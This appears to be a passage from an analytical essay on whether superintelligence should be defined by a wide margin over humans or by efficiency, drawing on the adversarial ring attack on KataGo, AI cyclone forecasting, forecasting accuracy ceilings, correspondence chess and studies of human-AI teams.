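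Developers can also remove the bias in training. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For storms between 2023 and 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were on average a day or more ahead of those from leading operational models, so its four-day forecast, for example, was about as good as another model's three-day forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use beat the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than they did globally.

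Forecasters foresee these errors by comparing an AI model with a physics-based one, or by fitting a correction by computer. Hardly anyone can foresee them without such tools, so the errors count against a model's efficiency only if the comparison group includes people with these tools.

### How each side can read the cases

These cases show that superiority does not imply efficiency, at least within a single domain. Yudkowsky can accept this, because his claim is about systems that are better than people in every cognitive domain. KataGo cannot read Wang and colleagues' paper, and FourCastNet cannot find out that its training data lacked strong cyclones. A general intelligence could do both and allow for what it learned.

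More thinking of the same kind is a poor way to correct a system's errors. Even when KataGo, a Go program, examined 10 million positions per move, it relied on a network that misjudged rings of stones. General intelligence would not guarantee that a system avoids every error humans can foresee either, since a system that finds far more flaws than people do might still miss one that people find.

Someone who prefers a margin definition can say that KataGo plays Go far better than people despite the ring, just as a weather model can be the best available and still misjudge the strongest storms. The argument is convincing for weather, because those storms are rare whichever model is forecasting. It is harder to make for Go, because opponents can choose what the program faces, and KataGo had no lead over Pelrine. No single ranking can order amateurs, the attacker and KataGo either, because amateurs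 beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs.

A margin definition therefore has to specify whether people may look for weak spots before the contest. This matters most in domains with opponents, such as computer security. A system that defends a network better than any human team on an average day could still lose to a team that had studied it for a month.

Critics doubt that any learned system will be free of such weak spots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to last as long as machines work differently from brains. Tseng and colleagues conclude that higher average ability and simple defences may not be enough to remove the weak spots. They chose Go because it should be an easy case, with fixed rules, few legal moves and programs far stronger than people. If repairs fail in Go, they expect repairs to be even harder in more open-ended tasks.

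### Whether the weak spots shrink

The dispute depends largely on whether weak spots shrink as systems get stronger. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but only slowly. The original attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, 82 percent at a million, and 72 percent at 10 million, which is about 2,400 times as much search.

Repairs have made some attacks harder. After the nine rounds of attack and repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, which won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. In weather, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat are nearly right overall, and WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts intensity better than leading operational models. But developers knew about these weaknesses and could work on them, so the improvements are little evidence about weaknesses that nobody has found.

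A better test would give the same number of experts the same computing power to look for correctable errors in each new generation of a system, and measure how much their corrections help. If they find fewer errors each time, and the errors matter less, that would support Yudkowsky's view that foreseeable errors disappear in very capable systems. If they find as many as before while the system's average lead over people keeps growing, a system could be far better than people for a long time without becoming efficient.

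An efficient system can still have weak spots, as long as the comparison group cannot find them. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its misjudgement of rings before their attack. Players who could not see this error could not correct it, so until then KataGo's play in such positions may have looked efficient to them. It was no longer efficient once they learned the method, even though the program had not changed.

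## Can a system be free of foreseeable errors without being far better?

KataGo was far better than people and still made errors they could see. Conversely, a system can be free of foreseeable errors without being far better than people if the *performance ceiling*, the best result any system could reach, is low. In the extreme case of a fair coin, a piece of paper that reads "50 percent" gives the best possible forecast of every toss. It is efficient relative to everybody, but no more accurate than anyone who gives the same answer.

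Noughts and crosses is similar, because a perfect program can only draw with people who know the best way to play.

Draughts, or checkers, is much harder, but it also ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved*. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The researchers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forwards from the start until they could connect the two. This gave them a strategy that never loses. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* quotes Schaeffer as saying that nobody alive can beat the full program, though someone who played perfectly could draw.

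By at least one measure, a perfect draughts player would be only slightly better than the best human. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues consider the greatest draughts player ever, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, while a perfect player would have lost none.

In draughts, unlike in most domains, there is a proof that no strategy can guarantee a better result.

However, a strategy that never loses may still miss chances to win. The draughts proof does not necessarily show how to win after an opponent blunders. In noughts and crosses, seven of the eight possible replies to a corner opening lose against good play, compared with only four of the eight replies to a centre opening. The corner is therefore the better opening against a child who replies at random. A program that always opens in the centre can avoid losing, so it can be efficient if that is its aim. It is not efficient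 if its aim is to win as often as possible, because people can suggest a better first move.

### An exception for low ceilings

Yudkowsky's margin definition makes an exception for games like these, in which a superintelligence only has to be "optimal". Without the exception, no system could qualify, because none can be far better than humans at noughts and crosses.

Bostrom's wording has no such exception. It would need one if many important domains had low ceilings, but not for a few trivial games, which are hardly "domains of interest" and which "virtually all" allows for anyway.

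Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, think that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible at many tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits performance in such areas. If they are right, a system could be as good as possible at everything and still not meet Bostrom's definition.

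Yudkowsky's exception would cover an optimal system, but it is too strict for one that falls just short. Suppose the best possible score on a task is 100, the best people score 98, and a system scores 99.9. The system is neither far ahead of people nor optimal, so it doesn't meet the definition. "Close to optimal" would be a more sensible requirement. Even then, people would need to know the best possible score, and they rarely do outside solved games.

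### How much markets add to a simple formula

One way to look for a ceiling in forecasting is to see how much accuracy improves as forecasters use more information. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with simple formulas. For American football, their formula gave the home team's chance of winning as

0.58 + (R_home − R_away) / 2.

Home teams win 58 percent of games, and each R is a team's share of wins in its last 16 games. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 4 of theirs, the formula gives the home team an 83 percent chance of winning.

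The researchers converted such chances into predicted differences in the final score. They calculated the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. For 97 films, they predicted the natural logarithm of opening weekend revenue from the number of screens and web searches for each film.

| Method | Error for football, in points | Error for films, on the log scale |
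|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only, or the average film's takings | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple formula | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

The markets' forecasts were better than the formula's by about 3 percent for football and 6 percent for films. When the film errors are converted from the log scale, the market's typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.9 and the formula's by about 2.0. In baseball, the market and a similar formula tied over nearly 20,000 games.

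Goel and colleagues also checked the football market for foreseeable errors. They fitted corrections for each team and for any bias toward the home side, then tested them on games not used in the fitting. The market's error stayed at 13.3 points. The average guess of enthusiasts in an online contest had an error of 13.4 points, so the market was only 1 percent better. The check covered only one family of corrections, and the researchers did not try combining the enthusiasts' guesses with the market's. Still, one would expect a market near a ceiling on accuracy to have no detectable bias and a tiny lead.

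One of the researchers, Daniel Reeves, returned to the subject in 2026 in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as forecasting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at them over the next couple of years. But he expects AI to eventually become "wildly superhuman at most things". He compares citing forecasting as evidence against superintelligence to pointing out that AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's game of pure luck.

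### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that sport is unusually hard to predict because people design it to be. Salary caps and draft systems spread talent evenly between teams, and nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Even a large advance in forecasting therefore looks small. Adding the teams' records to home advantage reduced the football error by 0.8 points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4, increasing the total improvement by half. In the film study, the formula already separated blockbusters from films showing on three screens, so the market had less to add.

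Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37 percent of the total. In those games, the Las Vegas market's error was 13.2 points and the formula's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small.

Alexander's stronger evidence comes from geopolitics. Professional forecasters on Metaculus have a Brier score about 0.13 better than someone who always answers 50 percent, compared with about 0.04 for sports markets. The Metaculus questions are therefore more predictable than football. But some of the professionals' advantage comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so these scores don't show how much a better forecaster could add.

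Alexander made three guesses to estimate what a better forecaster could add. His scale gives about −20 to someone who always answers 50 percent, 35 to professionals and 100 to perfect foresight. The last column of the table shows the average probability that a forecaster at the ceiling would give to an event that will happen, if a prediction market gave it a 50 percent chance.

| Guess at the ceiling | Assumption behind it | Average probability |
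|---|---|---|
| 56 | AI can improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple formulas | 54% |
| 65 | AI can improve on Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier experts | 56% |
| 85 | The best forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players, which he puts at about three pawns | 62% |

An average of 54 percent is more useful than it sounds. Suppose half of such events happen, and a calibrated forecaster gives half of the events a 64 percent chance and the rest a 36 percent chance. The forecaster's average for the events that happen is then about 54 percent. The market's Brier score on these questions is 0.25 and the forecaster's is 0.23. The other two guesses correspond to scores of about 0.22 and 0.19.

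These are rough guesses. Alexander describes some of the reference scores as napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI, and puts Samotsvety's own score anywhere from 40 to 50. That range matters a lot for the chess comparison, which assumes that the gap between Samotsvety and the ceiling is three times the gap between professionals and Samotsvety. If Samotsvety scores 40, it is 5 points ahead of professionals and the ceiling is 55, but if it scores 50, it is 15 points ahead and the ceiling is 95.

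Mixing forecasts gives firmer evidence, because if a mixture scores better than both forecasters, neither had the best possible score. On the larger set of questions that Alur and colleagues used, mixing AI forecasts with market prices improved on the market's score by 4 or 5 percent. The best possible score was therefore at least that much better than the market's, though nobody knows how much better.

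### How big a lead efficiency requires

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that efficiency requires a larger advantage in skill than winning most of the time does. Chess supports this, because on Arbital's scale, programs that always beat humans came about ten years before programs that human advice could not improve.

In the combination test, the required gap depends on how closely the system's errors correlate with the human's. A human forecast adds nothing to the system's when this correlation equals the system's typical error divided by the human's. If the human's typical error is 10, the system's must be 3 when the correlation is 0.3, which is a large lead, but 9.9 is enough when the correlation is 0.99.

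In that second case, the system's error variance is 98.01 and the human's is 100. If the errors follow a bell curve, the system is closer to the truth than the human on only about 52 questions in 100. Yet no weighted average of the two forecasts beats the system's forecast alone.

Forecasters' errors are this similar when nearly all of the error comes from chance, which affects every forecast alike. If no forecaster could achieve a typical error below 9.9, a system that reaches 9.9 must be efficient, because any useful correction would bring its error below that minimum. Chess players' errors are less alike. Two players often overlook different moves, and human play is far from the best possible, so the weaker player can sometimes see what the stronger one missed.

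A system close to a ceiling loses very little by being slightly inefficient. If the correlation were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the best combination of the two forecasts would give the human's about a quarter of the weight, but using it would reduce the system's error variance by only 0.25 percent. An improvement this small wouldn't count under a definition with a small tolerance.

A system can also become hard to correct by copying. A program that repeats a prediction market's price is no more accurate than the market, but anyone who cannot improve on the price cannot improve on the program either. That may include most forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters (people, AI systems, or groups of them) that ForecastBench had tested after showing them market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it, although the superforecasters'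 median and Cassi AI's system came close. Some of their forecasts might still have improved on the price when combined with it, which the analysis did not test.

Arbital gives a reason to expect low ceilings on performance to be uncommon. *Rich domain* defines a domain as *rich* if people can't search through all the best strategies and can't easily establish what is impossible. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that include drugging the opponent, bribing the referee and switching the pieces. Chess played strictly by the rules is not rich, according to *Logical game*, even though programs play it much better than people do. The supplement's claim therefore depends on how far a system can exceed human performance, whether or not the domain is rich.

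Richness also helps more with strategies than with estimates. A system that can bribe the referee might remove chance from the result of a football match, which a system that only forecasts the match cannot do. Low ceilings should therefore be more common for forecasts of events the system cannot influence.

### What low ceilings do to the dates

If superintelligence is defined by a margin over humans, a low ceiling can delay it or rule it out. Suppose AI must score 60 on Alexander's scale, 25 points more than professionals, to "greatly exceed" humans at forecasting. In his earlier post, he estimated that bots improve by 0.9 points a month. If they drew level with professionals in summer 2026 and kept improving at that rate, they would reach 60 around the end of 2028. But if the ceiling is 56, they will never reach 60.

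Efficiency does not require a minimum lead over people, so where the best possible forecasts are only slightly better than human ones, bots could become efficient soon after they match human accuracy. Matching it is not enough by itself, because two equally accurate teams that make different errors can still improve each other's forecasts. In domains with more room above human performance, a system can become far better than people before it becomes efficient, as happened in chess.

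When a system becomes superintelligent under Bostrom's definition depends on how many domains leave little room to outperform humans, and on whether "virtually all" allows for those exceptions. Under Yudkowsky's definition, it depends on when the last foreseeable errors disappear across all domains. Those errors will probably be in domains where people and machines make different mistakes.

The room for improvement over people also affects Arbital's claim that a system efficient in every domain is "almost surely superintelligent". If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are near the limit in many important domains, such a system might be only slightly better than people in those domains. If Reeves is right that forecasting is an exception, and that chess, mathematics and programming are better guides to what AI will do elsewhere, the system would probably be far better than people in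 most domains and also meet Bostrom's definition.

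## Which humans count, and does their help still improve the system?

A strong chess program may be efficient relative to an ordinary player but, according to Arbital, may not be relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. Time matters as well as skill, because the same grandmaster, given only ten seconds, might not notice that a move is bad.

A group can also foresee errors that none of its members could foresee alone. Suppose Ines, whose ferry guesses are always off by 10, guesses too high on wet market days and dry ordinary days, and too low on all others. Half of all days are wet, and half of the wet days and half of the dry ones are market days. Someone who knows only the weather, or only the market calendar, has an even chance of predicting whether her guess is too high or too low. Two people who combine this knowledge can predict it every time, so her guesses are efficient relative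 to each person alone but not relative to the pair.

If the comparison group is all of humanity, someone will always be right by luck. If eight billion people each tossed a coin every morning for 30 days to guess whether Ines would be too high or too low, about seven would be right every time. An error therefore counts as foreseeable only if people can tell in advance whose prediction to trust.

It is also unclear whether humanity's abilities include what people could discover with a computer. The ring attack on KataGo counts as human knowledge now that Go players such as Kellin Pelrine have learned it, just as a chess player's knowledge counts if it came from a book. But before a program found the attack, people could have foreseen KataGo's error only if their abilities include what their computers could have found.

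Yudkowsky's argument about the paperclip maximizer only requires comparing the maximizer with one listener, but to claim that an efficient system is almost surely superintelligent, we have to compare it with all of humanity.

### When advice adds nothing

Arbital's scale of ability describes efficiency differently. A system is efficient when advice from its human programmers or operators "contributes no marginal improvement" to its competence. This wording suggests an experiment in which people advise the system and testers see whether it does better.

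The result depends on whether the advice is used and who the opponent is. A system that ignores all advice would pass, so the testers must make sure somebody acts on it. A chess program that already wins every game against people can't improve its record against them, even if a grandmaster points out a real mistake. The advice can only make a visible difference against an opponent of about the program's own strength. Under Arbital's main definition, the mistake would count regardless of the opponent.

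Genewein and colleagues considered a similar definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They would measure this with a general intelligence score averaged over many tasks, so people could still correct the system at a few tasks if the score hardly changed. Arbital's definition would not allow this because it requires efficiency in every domain.

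They decided against the definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than the standard they adopted, which is beating tens of thousands of experts who have the technology of 2010. A system could beat all those experts and still improve when one of them pointed out a flaw. The bar could rise much further if people keep using AI to increase their own abilities. Second, they thought the definition would lead readers to overlook that people would still be needed to use a powerful system to produce things people find worthwhile, even if they could add no thinking to it.

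A high bar is acceptable for testing whether human advice is still worth paying for. The other objection is partly about the name, but it also raises a problem for any test of this kind. If a customer tells a system which of two house designs she prefers, she improves the final design by her own standards without correcting a mistake, because she has told the system what she wants. Testers therefore have to separate advice about what people want from advice about how to achieve it.

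### Chess players with engines

The rules of chess define the goal. People have combined their judgement with chess programs, called engines, in competition since 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each consulted a computer during a six-game match in León, Spain.

Human judgement mattered a lot at first. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a tournament open to teams of people and engines, and the best such team came third. These results fit Arbital's guess that engines were close to efficient by 2016.

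Correspondence players have days for each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, could still improve on engines under these conditions. In a 2017 tournament, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that he had thought of himself and checked with a computer before the game. Other people and engines had missed the move's strength because it seems to lose a piece unless one looks far enough ahead.

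In another game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an ending with an extra pawn. Edwards knew that this ending was a draw because his opponent could block any progress. He moved a rook instead and reached an ending he won. He had seen both that the engines' estimate was too high and that a better move existed, so the engines failed both of Yudkowsky's conditions.

Arbital's two entries can therefore both be roughly right about chess in 2016. People could add little in a game lasting an hour or two, but someone with days for each move and an engine to check ideas could still find mistakes.

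Edwards thinks that engines based on neural networks have since removed most of this advantage. In the world championship final that began in 2020, he tried to force an opponent's pawn forward by slow manoeuvring, a plan he hoped was too long for engines to detect. The pawn advanced one square after dozens of moves. He believed he could force it another square, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let the opponent claim a draw. He tried a different plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

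Nearly all games in these finals are now drawn. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted one ordinary win among 120 games in that final, excluding a clerical error and the games of a player who seems to have forfeited. Ten players shared the title in the next final, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), and the only wins came after one of the competitors died. Just over half the games in the current final had finished by August 2026, and all of those were drawn, according to Tani's 2026 report of the same name.

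| Final | Games counted | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd, 2020–2022 | 120 | 1 |
| 33rd, 2022–2025 | 126 | 0 |
| 34th, up to August 2026 | About 57 | 0 |

These draws don't prove that people have nothing to add. Chess may be a draw with best play, in which case an engine that never loses already gets the best possible result against an equally careful opponent, and even excellent advice would not change that. The finals also had no unaided engine as a control. Every competitor can combine an engine with personal judgement, so the results show only that no finalist's help was much better than another's.

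A better test would pit a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time. The games should start from unbalanced positions, which the organisers of the main engine championship use to reduce draws, and both sides should play each position twice, swapping colours. If the person helps, the team should score more than half the points.

Another way to detect small differences is to score draws more finely. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws at around 98 percent in many correspondence tournaments and announces a 13-player, 78-game trial of a new scoring system. A win scores 5–0, an equal draw 2–2, and a draw in which one side has extra material 3–1. However, this scoring changes the aim of the game. An engine built for ordinary chess might give up a pawn to reach a safe draw, and anyone who knew the new rules could correct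 it. That correction would be advice about what to aim for, not evidence about the engine's efficiency at ordinary chess.

### When a team does worse than the AI alone

In most other experiments, a person sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments of this and similar kinds from January 2020 to June 2023, yielding 370 effect sizes. The review appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024).

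Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average results, measured in standard deviations. Human-AI teams did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64, but on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of human and AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |
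| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

When the AI was the stronger partner, people usually made its results worse. They may have had no knowledge that the AI lacked, in which case it was efficient relative to them. Or they may have known something useful but overruled the AI in the wrong cases. If so, the AI's errors were foreseeable, and a better way of working together could have removed some of them.

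In one experiment in the review, an AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69 percent. If the AI's mistakes and the people's were unrelated, then in 100 hotel reviews both would be right about 40 times and both wrong about 12 times. They would disagree on the other 48, and the AI would be right on 33 of those. If people overruled the AI in 22 percent of the disagreements, chosen at random, they would score 69 percent, the same as in the experiment. So the result is what one would expect if people could not tell when to trust their own judgment over the AI's.

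But these people could still know something. On the same assumption, the AI is right 77 percent of the time when a person agrees with it and 69 percent of the time when they disagree. In both cases, the AI's answer is the best choice between "fake" and "real". But if the AI always claims to be 73 percent sure, anyone who hears the person's answer can improve that probability. The AI's probability estimates would then contain foreseeable errors, even though always accepting its answer was the best policy.

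The same researchers ran the test with pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Across the experiments in the review, telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no significant difference on average.

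To find out whether people know anything useful, testers can run a combination test. They collect people's answers before those people see the AI's, then combine the two sets of answers instead of letting people make the final decision. If the combination beats the AI alone, the people knew something that the AI's answers lacked, even if they would have used it badly when making the decision themselves.

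*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Mixed groups did better than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The comparison with groups of models is the most informative, because it shows that the doctors contributed more than another opinion to average. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the gain to people and models making systematically different errors.

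So none of those five models was efficient relative to the doctors, at least on written cases. Newer models may make fewer errors that doctors can correct. The radiologists in the 2026 study of chest X-rays could also improve a classifier's predictions.

### Better tools for the people

People's ability to correct a system also depends on their tools, which now include AI. In an experiment with 991 forecasters, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

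An improvement in people's forecasts can make an efficient system inefficient without any change to the system. Suppose that the system's forecasts have a typical error of 6, a person's forecasts have a typical error of 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The best mixture of the two then gives the person's forecast no weight. If a new tool cuts the person's typical error to 7.5 and the correlation stays the same, the best mixture gives the person's forecast 24 percent of the weight. The error variance falls from 36 to about 34, so the person can now help correct the system's errors.

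But a tool that works much like the system will probably make the person's errors more like the system's. If the correlation between their errors rises to 0.8, the person's help again doesn't improve the system. Better tools therefore raise the standard most when they make different mistakes from the system under test.

A person with a good enough tool may contribute nothing. An amateur who reads out Stockfish's moves can improve the play of almost any weaker chess program, but all of the improvement comes from Stockfish. Measuring the amateur's contribution requires comparing the team of amateur and Stockfish to Stockfish alone.

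The definitions differ in how firmly they fix the people and their tools.

| Definition | People | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, in Arbital's main entry | Anyone from one reader to all of humanity | Not fixed |
| Efficiency, on Arbital's scale | The AI's programmers or operators | Not fixed |
| Bostrom, in one passage of his 2014 book | "the best current human minds" | Not fixed |
| Genewein and colleagues' adopted standard | Tens of thousands of experts | Technology of 2010, for ten years |
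| Human obsolescence | A large group | The system itself, with no stated limit on other AI |

A fixed date keeps the standard from rising with every new tool, which matters to anyone predicting when superintelligence will arrive. If the standard keeps moving, each advance in AI can improve both the system and the people trying to correct it, so the date when the system becomes efficient may keep getting later. Bostrom's definition is less sensitive to better tools, because a system far ahead of people will usually stay ahead when their tools improve slightly. Under the efficiency definition, a single discovery can reveal an error in a system that had seemed efficient.

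A weather service deciding whether to keep its forecasters needs a standard based on what people can do now, because what experts could do in 2010 doesn't show whether people with this year's software can improve this year's model.

One could also define efficiency relative to experts with the technology of 2010. They could not have trained a modern neural network to search for KataGo's weakness, so they would have had to find it by studying the program's play. If they failed, KataGo would count as efficient at Go by that standard, even though Pelrine beat it without a computer.
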